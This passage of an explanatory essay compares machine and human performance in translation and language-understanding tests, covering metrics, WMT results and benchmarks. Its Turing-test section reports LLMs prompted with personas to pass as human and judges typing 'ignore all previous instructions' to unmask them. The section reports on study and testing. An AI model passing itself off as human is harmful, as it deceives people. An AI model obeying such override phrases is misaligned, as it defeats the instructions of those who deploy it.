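and the decoder receives the weighted sum Σ a<sub>i</sub>v<sub>i</sub>. The weights add up to 1, and a word whose key closely matches the query gets most of the weight. Nobody writes rules for what should match. Training adjusts the numbers that produce q, k and v until the human translations in the training data become more probable. Early neural systems usually still took one sentence at a time, so the football was out of their reach as well.

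LLMs also use attention, but developers train them mainly on ordinary text, which is far more plentiful than translated text. Their input is a prompt, which can contain a whole document, a list of preferred terms and instructions. The model predicts the next word fragment, adds it to the text and repeats this until the translation is complete. If the prompt contains both duck sentences, the model has to choose a meaning for "duck" very early, because the French begins *Il a* for the bird and *Il l'a* for the movement. At that point attention can use "afraid", "football" and "hitting" as well as "duck", and together these words make the movement a far more likely meaning.

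Users can also give instructions that supply what the text leaves out, which a phrase table doesn't allow. For example, English "you" doesn't show whether the French should be the familiar *tu* or the polite *vous*, but the user can tell the model who is speaking to whom.

### Which premise failed?

Bar-Hillel's argument rests on the claims that good translation sometimes requires knowledge of the world and that a machine cannot acquire that knowledge. Victor Yngve, who worked on machine translation at MIT, likewise thought that a machine would have to "understand" what it was translating, but he told ALPAC he was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible.

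The claim that translation requires knowledge of the world has held up well. *The Box is in the Pen* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025; first published in 2020) tested neural systems on 1,200 Chinese examples that require common sense. One phrase, for instance, can mean either "the crocodile who ate the tourist" or "ate the tourist's crocodile". For each example, the researchers supplied a right and a wrong English translation and checked which one the system rated as more probable. The better system, trained on nine million sentence pairs, scored 60.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. So a network could learn a lot about how Chinese corresponds to English and still do little better than chance when the choice depended on how the world works.

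Part of what looks like knowledge of the world is only knowledge of which words go together. He and colleagues noticed that many of their easier examples could be solved this way, for instance because "leg" and "table" often appear together. Bar-Hillel's inkstand sentences show the limit of this shortcut because they contain the same words in different orders.

His claim that machines could not acquire the knowledge is the one that proved wrong. He assumed that people would have to write the encyclopedia and put it into the machine. The computer scientist Doug Lenat spent about forty years trying to do that with his Cyc project, which never came close to producing a general translator. LLMs acquire much of the same information as a by-product of predicting text, because information about the usual sizes of boxes and playpens helps a model predict sentences about them. Liu, Wang and colleagues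 confirmed in *Revisiting Commonsense Reasoning in Machine Translation* that adding knowledge from such general training helps neural translation systems with common sense.

*Language models imply world models* (2026), a post on the blog The Universe of Discourse, describes asking Anthropic's Claude about Bar-Hillel's sentence. Claude took "pen" to mean a playpen or animal pen, because a box wouldn't fit inside a writing pen. This alone proves little, since the sentence is famous and, as the post points out, was probably in Claude's training data. A later question was less predictable. Claude first took "what color is the king" to be about something like a chess piece. When told that the sentence was translated from German, it switched to playing cards, because German card players call a suit *Farbe*, or "colour". Bar-Hillel thought nobody could supply a machine with enough obscure facts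 of this kind. Claude's judgement wasn't flawless, as it also accepted "what soot was the king" as a plausible question. A translation can be right whether or not using facts in this way amounts to understanding.

Bar-Hillel's point about infinitely many facts fails for a related reason. An LLM doesn't need a separate entry for every number of chairs that a room doesn't contain. It uses a fixed set of weights to compute an answer when the text requires one, which is roughly the ability he said nobody knew how to build.

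Long chains of explicit reasoning don't seem to be the main reason machines translate well either. Li, Ji and Tiedemann (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation*, tested twelve LLMs that can write out intermediate steps before answering, using test sets that included the one from He and colleagues. For general-purpose models, quality rose slightly with a little reasoning and then levelled off. Forcing them to continue past the point where they would have stopped lowered 55 of 64 scores. The models were fairly small, and the scores measured overall quality rather than success with ambiguous words, so this is only indirect evidence. Extra reasoning did help most of the mid-sized models correct their own drafts, a job Bar-Hillel thought required a human.

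Better software, more computing and a huge supply of digital text proved him wrong. He was right in 1960 that nobody had a workable plan for giving a machine this knowledge, but wrong to conclude that no such plan was "imaginable" and later that there would "never" be one. His case for post-editors is harder to dismiss, because it requires only that machines sometimes miss what a reader would find obvious, as current systems did with the two nurses who share a men's world record.

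## Do machines now translate as well as professional translators?

On ordinary written text in widely used languages, the best systems now score about as well as the professionals they were compared with, and sometimes better. People still do better on speech, and on sentences that volunteers picked because machines get them wrong. For most of the world's languages, nobody has made a proper comparison. All of these results depend on how the translations were scored, and scoring is difficult because almost any sentence has many good translations.

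### How to score a translation

BLEU, a formula from 2002 that researchers still use, measures how much of the machine's wording also occurs in the reference translation. For phrases of n words, the precision p<sub>n</sub> is the share of the machine's phrases that the reference contains. BLEU combines the precisions for phrases of one to four words:

BLEU = BP × (p<sub>1</sub> × p<sub>2</sub> × p<sub>3</sub> × p<sub>4</sub>)<sup>1/4</sup>

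BP is a penalty for short output. It equals 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference and shrinks if the output is shorter.

BLEU scores a translation by the words and phrases it shares with a reference translation, so it can score a wrong translation above a correct one. For the German sentence *Der Zug nach Basel fällt heute aus*, the reference might be "The train to Basel is cancelled today". "Today's service to Basel will not run" is also correct, but it shares only "to Basel" with the reference, and with no three-word phrase in common it scores 0. "The train to Basel is delayed today" is wrong, but it shares six of its seven words with the reference, four of its six two-word phrases, three of its five three-word phrases and two of its four four-word phrases. Its score is (6/7 × 4/6 × 3/5 × 2/4)<sup>1/4</sup>, or 0.64. Researchers normally compute BLEU over a whole test set,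 which evens out some of these errors, but good translations that differ from the reference still lose points.

A learned metric is a neural network trained on translations with human quality scores to predict the score a person would give. COMET and MetricX are well-known examples. Learned metrics can detect that "will not run" means much the same as "is cancelled". They often agree with people better than word-matching does (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026, *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*), but they do worse on languages and kinds of text missing from their training data.

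For *In the Blind*, Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026) had seven models translate 3,277 documents in up to 26 ways and used learned metrics to pick the best version of each. About 145 of the selected translations were in the wrong language. Of 198 documents that should have been in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian, because the metrics gave fluent Russian higher scores than correct Kazakh. On the previous year's translations, the metrics agreed with human evaluators about which of two was better only 56 to 58% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

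Names also cause problems for automatic metrics. In *REBEAL*, Kim and colleagues changed names in the reference translations, for example replacing the painter Vicente Siso with Pablo Picasso, and scored the same machine translations again. The two best learned metrics gave a higher score with the altered reference than with the original in roughly a quarter of cases.

For these reasons WMT relies on people for its rankings. Under MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), professionals mark every error and label its type and severity. In the usual formula, also used by Almaghout and colleagues, a major error adds 5 penalty points, a minor one 1 and a punctuation error 0.1. "Delayed" is a major error, so the wrong translation about the train gets 5 penalty points. A strict evaluator might find "service" a little vague and give the correct translation 1. MQM therefore ranks the two translations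 correctly, while BLEU reverses them.

ESA (Error Span Annotation) is quicker. Evaluators mark major and minor errors without classifying them, then score the translation from 0 to 100. In *Contrastive ESA* (2026), Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues added descriptions to the scale and showed evaluators several translations side by side. On their scale, a translation scores 85 or more if its meaning is complete and its wording perfectly natural, and 20 or less if it violates the meaning. The two sentences about the train might get 90 and 20.

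Even professionals disagree a lot about how good a translation is. In the main *Contrastive ESA* trial, two evaluators' scores for the same translation differed by 17 to 20 points on average. This noise makes it harder to detect a difference between machine and human translations. If each received 100 independent scores with a standard deviation of 20 points, the smallest statistically significant gap in a standard test would be about 1.96 × 20 × √(2/100), or 5.5 points. A study with fewer scores could miss an even larger gap and appear to show parity.

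### The parity claim of 2018

In March 2018, Microsoft announced that its system had matched professional translators on Chinese to English news. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018), Hassan, Aue and colleagues had bilingual crowd workers score single sentences from WMT's 2017 test set, and found no significant difference between the machine's scores and the professionals'. Microsoft's researchers had defined parity as the absence of such a difference, so the claim was true by their definition.

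Läubli, Sennrich and Volk replied the same year in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* They asked professional translators to compare Microsoft's output with human translations, either as single sentences or as whole documents. When judging the accuracy of single sentences, the translators chose the machine 50% of the time and the human 41%. When judging the accuracy of whole documents, they chose the human 52% of the time and the machine 37%. The translators found the human translations more fluent for both sentences and documents.

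This is probably because the machine translated each sentence separately. In one article it gave the same phone service several English names, an error readers can't see when they judge one sentence at a time. Other critics pointed out that some of the Chinese text had itself been translated from English, which makes it easier to translate back. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk left those articles out of their study.

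WMT has since moved to judging sentences in the context of their documents, so this objection applies less to its later results. LLMs can also now translate whole documents.

### The record at WMT

WMT's evaluators score the human reference as though it were another system. Kim and colleagues checked where the references ranked in the MQM campaigns from 2022 to 2024.

| Year | Language pair | Rank of the human reference |
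|---|---|---|
| 2022 | English to German | 1st and 3rd of 16 (two references) |
| 2022 | English to Russian | 1st of 16 |
| 2022 | English to Chinese | 1st of 13 |
| 2023 | English to German | 1st of 13 |
| 2023 | Hebrew to English | 1st of 13 |
| 2023 | Chinese to English | 12th of 16 |
| 2024 | English to German | 6th and 9th of 19 (two references) |
| 2024 | English to Spanish | 8th of 15 |
| 2024 | Japanese to Chinese | 2nd of 15 |

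A human reference translation came first in five of the six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three in 2024. The reference that lost in 2023 was probably a poor translation, since it finished behind most of the machines in a year when the other references won. The choice of translator also matters, as the two English to German references in 2024 finished three places apart. Nine results are a small sample, and the human entries may have worsened in 2024 while the machines improved.

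The larger 2025 campaign, reported in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), compared 60 systems and collected human judgements for 15 language pairs. In six pairs, the human translation was in the winning cluster, the group of entries statistically indistinguishable from the best. In the other nine, at least one machine was significantly better. The organisers had sought out difficult texts, so easy material can't explain the machines' success.

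The human entry's exact rank is uncertain, though. The *Contrastive ESA* trial used English to Japanese texts from the same campaign, with nine machine translations and one by a professional. The professional came fifth when evaluators saw one translation at a time and third when they saw three together, with 81.3 points in the latter case to 83.2 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least two machines outscored the professional in every version of the trial, but it used only 97 segments, so a gap of two points is weak evidence.

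A machine translation can also be better than a person's in one respect and worse in another. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports that machines now surpass the human reference in accuracy, and that different evaluation methods rank the same systems inconsistently. A single score depends on how much weight is given to accuracy and how much to style, and no weighting is obviously right.

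### People came first again in 2026

WMT (2026) changed how it obtained human translations by writing a new brief for the translators and encouraging post-editing. Many language pairs had no human translation. Evaluators also compared several translations at once.

Kanojia and colleagues reanalysed the human scores for 16 of the language pairs. Translators who worked from scratch came first among the 44 entries. Post-editors came eighth, behind six of the participating systems, but they rise to second if the average counts every document equally instead of every segment.

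The reason is that each spoken document counts as one segment, while a software document can have up to 37. In the set that Kanojia and colleagues' own entry covered, speech made up 20% of the segments but 66% of the documents. Averaging by document therefore gives speech more than three times the weight that averaging by segment does, and people have a clearer advantage over machines on speech. The translators working from scratch came first under both methods.

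The human translators' lead was probably small. They averaged 83.7 points on the 1,363 segments that Kanojia and colleagues could compare with their own entry. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged about 82.7 on a larger set of segments in more languages. Because the texts were partly different, a one-point gap doesn't establish that the human translators were better overall.

On some kinds of text, there was no detectable gap between machine and human translation. Kanojia and colleagues entered a translation assembled from the output of several models, using a metric to choose between them. It tied with the post-editors on news and with the translators working from scratch on software text, with a margin of error of about three points in each case.

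An automatic judge ranked the people very differently. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, had an LLM score the entries before the human results came out. On average, the post-editors ranked 1.3 and the translators working from scratch ranked 13.3. The researchers suggested that the LLM might be rewarding polish, or scoring translations that keep the original's structure too high and freer ones too low. The human scores support the second explanation, because human evaluators liked the freer translations best. The evaluators marked more errors in these than in the post-edited versions, 1.22 per segment against 0.81, but slightly fewer major ones.

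It would still be rash to tell translators to discard the machine's draft, because the two groups mostly worked on different language pairs. The post-editors worked on English to German and Chinese to Japanese, for example, while the others worked on English to Icelandic and English to Estonian. A fair test would have the same translators translate the same texts with and without the machine's draft.

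### How good is a reference translation?

Test organisers usually buy their reference translations from agencies. Agencies commonly charge by the word, which gives a translator little reason to spend long on a difficult phrase. The translator may not know the subject, can't ask the author what a sentence means, and may have no colleague to check the result. For important work, clients pay for more than this. The international standard for translation services, ISO 17100, requires a second person to revise the translation against the original.

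For *Evaluating Optimal Reference Translations* (2023), researchers had expert translators produce the best English to Czech versions they could, without the usual constraints. Evaluators rated these versions significantly higher than the standard references. A machine that beats a WMT reference has therefore beaten an ordinary professional translation, possibly a hurried one. That is an achievement, because many clients buy work of that standard, but it doesn't show that the machine would beat a good translator with a reviser and enough time.

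The 2026 result fits this explanation, since people came first again after they got a better brief. But WMT changed the evaluation method and the texts in the same year, so the brief may not be the reason.

Some evidence also comes from localisation, the commercial work of adapting software and other products for a new market. Haemmerl, Bretschner and Wuebker (2026), in *LocQE*, had annotators compare raw machine translations with versions a human editor had approved. The annotators preferred the edited version 61% of the time and the machine's 14%, and had no preference in the remaining quarter of cases. So editors usually improved the text, but many of their changes were matters of taste or made it worse. The comparison also favours the editors, because they could keep whatever the machine had got right.

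### The Last Translation Benchmark

WMT measures how well systems translate a sample of texts, whereas Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) collected only failures. Their Last Translation Benchmark has 3,456 examples in 109 languages, from 260 contributors. For each example, a contributor writes a text, a correct translation and one or more rules that describe the mistake to look for. In the example of the two nurses who share a men's world record, the rule is that the Czech word must not imply that the nurses are women. A second contributor who knows both languages checks that the example is fair and the mistake serious.

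An LLM scores each system by checking its translations against the rules, and a translation has to satisfy every rule for its example. This is easier than judging quality in general. A model that overlooked the nurses' sex while translating may overlook it again while judging, but it can check the gender of a word when told to.

The researchers used 911 text examples for the main comparison. They also had 22 people fluent in both languages score a sample of 317 examples with ESA, first without seeing the rules and then with them.

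| Translation | Satisfied every rule | Human score, rules hidden | Human score, rules shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor's own | about 99% | 81 | 91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | about 42% | 77 | 68 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 32% | not tested | not tested |
| Google Translate | about 2% | 39 | 28 |

The first column exaggerates the gap between people and machines, since the benchmark includes only texts that most systems fail and a human translation passes. Contributors made ten attempts on average before they had a valid example. The same person wrote the human translation and the rules, so the human score is high by construction. Both the human and machine scores also depend on which LLM does the checking. With six different ones, the human score ranged from 90% to 99.9% and Gemini's from 37% to 44%. Nobody gave the 911 sentences to professionals who had never seen them, so the benchmark doesn't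 measure how often a working translator would make the same mistakes.

The check with 22 people is more informative. With the rules hidden, Gemini was only four points behind, even though contributors had chosen these sentences because machines fail on them. When the evaluators saw the rules, the gap grew to 23 points. The rules probably both alerted them to serious mistakes they had missed and made them attach too much importance to one detail. Missed mistakes are a worry for WMT too, because its evaluators have no such rules.

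The researchers then put the human-written rules into the models' instructions. The average share of translations that satisfied every rule rose from 7% to 90%. So the models mostly had the vocabulary and grammar they needed but had trouble identifying what mattered. However, some rules give the answer away, such as one that says *babka* means a pastry in this sentence. Others help less, such as the rule that the result must be a creative pun.

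When the models wrote their own rules before translating, they reached only 13%. To write a useful rule, a model first has to detect the problem, and that was the hard part. The organisers of WMT26's task on specialist terms seem to have reached a similar conclusion, since the conference programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* gives their findings the subtitle "The Hard Part is Finding the Terms, Not Using Them". A client who already knows where a text is tricky can get a good translation by pointing out those places, but often only someone who can translate the text would know where they are.

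### Newer models, and the ones people use

The models in these comparisons are no longer the newest. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan team, 2026) tested several later ones on 20 of WMT26's language pairs, with two LLMs as judges. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 89.5 out of 100, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 89.2, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 87.1. Microsoft Translator, a conventional translation service, scored 66.5.

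These scores can't show whether the new models match professionals, because Tencent did not have the judges score any human translations. LLM judges are also unreliable when comparing models with human translators. In the study by Zouhar and colleagues, all six general-purpose LLM judges gave Gemini 3.1 Pro higher marks than the human translations, although Gemini had broken the rules in most of the examples. Some judges also favour their own work. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, one of the two judges in Tencent's comparison, received the highest score, 92.6, but its lead over the runner-up disappeared with a different judge.

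Differences in quality between products may explain why much of the public still distrusts machine translation. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026), a report on a translation model from the AI company Cohere, includes scores for well-known services on the WMT26 texts. Google Translate scored 68, DeepL's newest system 81 and Cohere's own model 84. An LLM did the judging, and Cohere has an interest in the result. Still, the 13-point gap between Google Translate and DeepL is large, and people who know machine translation from a free website may never have seen what the best systems can do.

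### Speech, literature and smaller languages

People are still most clearly ahead in translating speech. For WMT26's spoken texts, the systems could work from an automatic transcript with recognition errors, while the evaluators judged the translations against the original video. Translators and post-editors both averaged 83 points on these texts. The figures from Kanojia and colleagues imply an average of about 79 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, though it covered more languages. Transcript errors can carry over into the translation, and a transcript leaves out the speaker's tone and whatever is on the screen.

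These were recordings, so the systems could process the whole text before translating it. WMT's results don't cover live interpreting, where systems have to start before the speaker has finished. A German speaker may put the main verb at the end of a long sentence, so the interpreter has to wait for it or guess.

Literary translation is difficult for machines and also difficult to score. *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?* (Zhang, Zhao and Eger, 2024) compared published translations with the output of nine systems. In nearly 60% of cases, students using MQM, a scoring method that counts errors, did not rate the human translation above the machine versions. A dull, literal translation may not contain any errors. When evaluators instead picked the best and worst versions, they identified the human one 80 to 100% of the time. Overall, the study found the published translations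 consistently better than the machine versions, which were more literal and less varied.

The systems in that study are two years old, so the gap has probably shrunk. But style is still a weak point that developers have to work on. People who checked early versions of Cohere's model found that it handled tone, formality and idioms poorly, and Kocmi and colleagues had to create special training data for each. Nobody seems to have shown that a current model can translate a whole novel as well as a good literary translator, and error counts wouldn't be enough to show it.

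Automatic scores look surprisingly good for smaller languages. When Tencent's Hunyuan team tested 64 lower-resource languages paired with English, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 93.8 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 95.1, about as high as for 33 larger languages. If these scores were reliable, the shortage of text in most low-resource languages would hardly matter any more.

There are good reasons to doubt them. Meta published the test sentences in 2022, so the models may have seen them in training. The judges are also least reliable in languages with little text. When Cohere used an LLM judge to train its model, quality fell in a few low-resource languages, a drop that Kocmi and colleagues attribute to the judge. In Tencent's own results, judges disagreed about translation between Mandarin and five other languages of China, including Tibetan and Uyghur. The main pair of judges gave GPT-6.1 Sol 92 points,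 and another judge gave it 72.

Human evaluation doesn't fully solve the problem. Almaghout and colleagues found that evaluators also agree with one another much less in low-resource languages. Ten of the 16 language pairs that Kanojia and colleagues studied had no human translation to compare with, including English into Kazakh, Belarusian and Armenian. For these pairs, WMT26 can show which system is best but not whether it matches a professional. In many smaller languages, the practical alternative to a machine is no translation at all, so a system can be very useful even if it falls well short of parity.

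### Time to edit

Translated, a translation company based in Rome, measures progress by "time to edit", the average number of seconds per word that a professional translator spends checking and fixing machine output. In 2022 the company reported that this had fallen from about 3.5 seconds in 2015 to about 2 seconds. It also said that top translators need about 1 second per word to check a colleague's work. If time to edit keeps falling at the same rate, about 0.21 seconds a year, it will reach 1 second in 2027. The company forecast that machine output would then take no longer to correct than a professional's translation.

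The measure has an advantage over benchmarks because it comes from paid work on an enormous amount of ordinary text. But the forecast comes from a company that sells the product, and it relies on the company's own data. Time to edit can also fall for reasons other than better translation. The editing software may improve, clients may send easier texts, or editors may come to trust the machine and stop reading closely. A rare but disastrous mistake barely affects the average editing time, especially if the editor misses it. The decline must also slow at some point, because the same straight line would reach zero editing time in about 2031.

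### Translators' work

Machine translation has already cost translators work. In *Lost in Translation* (2025), Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes found that employment of translators grew more slowly in American regions where people used Google Translate more. They estimated that the United States would otherwise have had about 28,000 more translators' jobs by 2023. In a 2024 survey by Britain's Society of Authors, 36% of translators said they had already lost work because of generative AI, and 43% said their income had fallen, though people who have lost work may be more likely to answer such a survey. Much of the remaining work is post-editing machine translations, for which clients usually pay less per word. Translators can lose work even if machines don't translate as well as they do, because a client may accept a slightly worse translation that costs almost nothing.

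## How do machines compare with people on tests of language understanding?

Since around 2020, the best systems have scored about as well as people, or better, on most English tests designed to measure understanding. In short text chats, judges can no longer tell a real person from a suitably prompted LLM. People still do better in spoken conversation and probably in some smaller languages. They may also answer more consistently when asked the same question again.

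Translation tests understanding only indirectly, because a system can miss an ambiguity and still translate the sentence correctly if the target language has the same ambiguity. For a more direct test, researchers wrote questions that a reader can answer only by working out what the text means.

### The trophy and the suitcase

In 2010, the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test made of paired sentences, and named it after an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis. The best-known pair is Levesque's own:

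*The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large.*

*The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.*

If an object doesn't fit into a container, either the object is too large or the container is too small, so "it" is the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. The grammar is identical, so a reader can work out what "it" refers to only from the changed word and some knowledge of packing. A French translator has to make the same choice, writing *il* for the trophy and *elle* for the suitcase.

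Simple tricks don't work on both questions in a pair. A program that always chooses the nearest noun, for example, will pick the suitcase both times and be right once. Levesque also excluded pairs that a program could solve by knowing which words often occur together. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a racecar that passes a school bus because "it" was going so fast. "Racecar" and "fast" appear together so often that a program can answer without any knowledge of the scene.

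In a 2016 contest, no system did much better than chance. According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the first system to beat chance on the standard collection scored 57.1% in 2018. The record rose to 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% that November. These later systems were networks trained on ordinary text and then on many similar pronoun problems.

Whether a score of 90% matches people depends on which people it is compared with. Some researchers called that score human-like, but Kocijan and colleagues expected human readers to score close to 100%. The system that scored 90.1% got only about 79% on WinoGrande, compared with 94% for people. WinoGrande is a larger collection whose creators filtered out many items with giveaway word patterns.

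The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned in 2011 that the Winograd Schema Challenge would produce clever techniques for one kind of sentence without solving the wider problem. Kocijan and colleagues, who include some of the test's creators, now agree that solving Winograd schemas doesn't show that a machine can reason with common sense in general.

### GLUE and SuperGLUE

GLUE, a benchmark from 2018, combined nine language tasks into one score, so a system couldn't do well by mastering a single type of question. In one kind of task, the system reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. For instance, "The guitarist sold her car" implies that she once had a car, but not that she needed money. Systems had passed the human average of 87.1 by the summer of 2019.

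Researchers had already prepared a harder replacement, SuperGLUE, on which systems based on BERT scored nearly 20 points below people, according to *SuperGLUE* (2019). People kept that lead for less than two years. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) records an average score of 90.3 for Microsoft's DeBERTa, against 89.8 for people. But DeBERTa didn't beat people on every task.

*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examines where the human scores came from. The table compares the human score on each task with the best score among the five leading systems at the time.

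| Task | What the reader has to do | People | Best system | How researchers measured people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Answer a yes-or-no question about a passage | 89.0 | 92.4 | 100 items, majority vote of five workers |
| MultiRC | Answer questions that draw on several sentences | 81.8 | 89.6 | 166 items, majority vote of four people |
| ReCoRD | Fill in a missing name using common sense | 91.7 | 96.4 | Workers paid about $3.60 an hour |
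| RTE | Decide whether one text implies another | 93.6 | 96.0 | 500 items, majority vote of five workers |
| WiC | Decide whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | 80.0 | 77.7 | 300 items, average of individual scores |
| WSC | Choose what a pronoun refers to | 100.0 | 98.6 | 100 items, majority vote of five workers |

Some of these methods favour people. If five people each get 80% of the answers right and their errors are independent, their majority vote will be right 94% of the time. Real errors tend to fall on the same confusing items, so the gain is smaller in practice, but a panel's score still doesn't measure how well one person does. No system can beat a human baseline of 100%, so machines never officially passed people on the pronoun task.

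Other choices favour the machines. Developers could train them on hundreds or thousands of examples of each task, while the workers got a short practice session and sometimes very low pay. The samples were also small. A score of 89% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the gap on BoolQ could be due to chance.

Some of the official answers are wrong. According to one BoolQ passage, shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo. The question is whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel, and the official answer is yes, so anyone who understood the passage would lose a point.

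Shortcuts in the data raised machine scores further. To build tests of whether one sentence implies another, researchers had paid workers to write sentences that contradict a given one, and many workers put in a word such as "nobody" or "never". In 2018, Suchin Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple program to answer from the workers' sentences alone. It got 67% right on one widely used collection and 53% on MultiNLI, which is part of GLUE. Guessing would get about a third right. A person who hasn't studied thousands of items can't exploit these word patterns.

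The record scores also belonged to specialised systems. When other researchers gave ChatGPT some of the same tasks without task-specific training, it scored 58 on a test of causes and effects, compared with 99.4 for the best specialised system and 50 for guessing. The 2021 record therefore implied little about how well a system that could answer any question would do. ChatGPT's score is now mainly of historical interest, because general-purpose LLMs have improved enormously since then.

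### The Turing test

Alan Turing proposed a test in 1950 in which a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine, then decides which is which. The test looked demanding because the judge can raise any subject and follow up on a weak answer, which a fixed list of questions doesn't allow.

In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) used a simpler version of the test. Each judge talked to only one partner for five minutes, and so had no real person to compare the machine with. Judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time and real people 67% of the time. They took ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, for a human 22% of the time.

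Jones and Bergen then ran the three-party version that Turing described, and reported it in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). They published the full results, along with a longer test, in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 paid online workers. Each played eight games, four as the judge and four as the human the judge had to identify. The judge chatted with the human and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which one was human. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained, with a median length of eight messages over 4.2 minutes.

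The researchers told every LLM that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge it was human. They also supplied recent news and details that the participants would know, such as the pay. In a longer "persona" prompt, they also told the model to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They chose this persona after trying five prompts and seven models.

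| System | Judged human by students | Judged human by online workers | Both groups | Real person judged human instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | 79% |

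A score of 50% would mean that judges did no better than chance. Careless judges would also produce that score, but they would have chosen ELIZA about half the time too, and these judges chose it much less often. GPT-4.5 with the persona did significantly better than the real people in both groups. Llama with the persona did better than the real people among online workers, but the difference among students was not statistically significant.

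Jones and Bergen explain that a machine can seem more human than real people because judges choose whoever best fits their idea of a person. They suggest that the human participants might have done as well as the machine if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old.

The judges did little to test understanding. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. One of the more reliable signs of a real person was lacking knowledge that an AI would have. To pass, a model therefore has to avoid showing some of its abilities, so the test is a rather poor measure of comprehension.

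The persona's large effect points to a weakness. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so. Similarly, in the Last Translation Benchmark, models did very well with rules that people had written and poorly with their own.

### Longer chats and tougher judges

Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 online workers, who had to chat for fifteen minutes instead of five. The median conversation had 22 messages. GPT-4.5 was no longer available, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. Judges took GPT-5 for the human 59% of the time, Llama 3.1 56% and ELIZA 17%. Online workers had chosen Llama and ELIZA as the human somewhat more often in the five-minute test, so the extra time may have helped a little, but judges were still no better than chance at telling either LLM from the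 real person.

Judges have done better in some other experiments. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, first had people chat for two minutes with a single partner, always an AI with a human-like persona. Only 44% identified it as an AI. The researchers then let judges compare the AI with a real person for five minutes, offered them a bonus for correctly identifying the AI, and quizzed them on the instructions. With these changes, 71% were right. But the model was Llama 3.2 1B, and the Llama that passed has about 400 times as many weights. Because several conditions changed at once, nobody can tell how much the bonus mattered.

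In *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025), which had no time limit, judges identified GPT-4 Turbo 97% of the time, according to Rahimov and colleagues. This seems to conflict with the fifteen-minute result, but it isn't clear that time made the difference, because the model was older and the players and instructions were different.

Expert judges would provide a better test. In the tests by Jones and Bergen, people who said they knew a lot about LLMs, or often used chatbots, were no better at finding the human. People who practise, get feedback or study LLMs for a living might still do better, and Jones and Bergen recommend testing experts. The most accurate judges in their first two studies typed nonsense or told their partner to ignore all previous instructions. Few judges tried either tactic, so those who did may simply have been better judges.

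Using a smaller language didn't help judges much. For *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), researchers ran the test in Finnish, expecting Finnish culture to help judges identify the machine. In 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. With so few games, judges who are right about two-thirds of the time when they decide could also have produced this result.

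Group chats have given mixed results. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues put 17 people and 19 LLMs into three-minute, four-member chats and found that participants still sometimes mistook models for people. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants read whole discussions instead of joining in, and picked out the human one 61% of the time. They did worse when Llama 3 had written the artificial discussion than when GPT-4o had.

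Machines most clearly fall short of passing in speech. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people correctly classified 84% of spoken dialogues between a human and a machine. They also mislabelled about 30% of the dialogues between two humans, so some of their success may have come from a tendency to suspect a machine. A machine's voice or timing can also reveal it even when it understands every word, so this tests speaking as well as comprehension.

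### What remains hard

Machines matched people on short examples of implied meaning several years ago. For example, if someone asks, "Did you leave fingerprints?", the reply "I wore gloves" means no. In *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (2023), Laura Ruis and colleagues tested people and models on such exchanges. People averaged about 86%, and GPT-4 did equally well after seeing worked examples with step-by-step reasoning.

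Using a hint buried in a long document is harder. In *NoLiMa* (2025), Ali Modarressi and colleagues hid a sentence in a long text, such as one saying that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and asked models which character had been to Dresden. The opera house is in Dresden, but the question and the sentence share no distinctive word that a model could search for. GPT-4o answered 99.3% of such questions correctly in short texts and 69.7% in texts of 32,000 word fragments, about the length of a short novel. Most other models' scores fell much further. Newer models are probably better at this. The researchers didn't test people, who would take more than an hour to read the text and might well forget the hint too.

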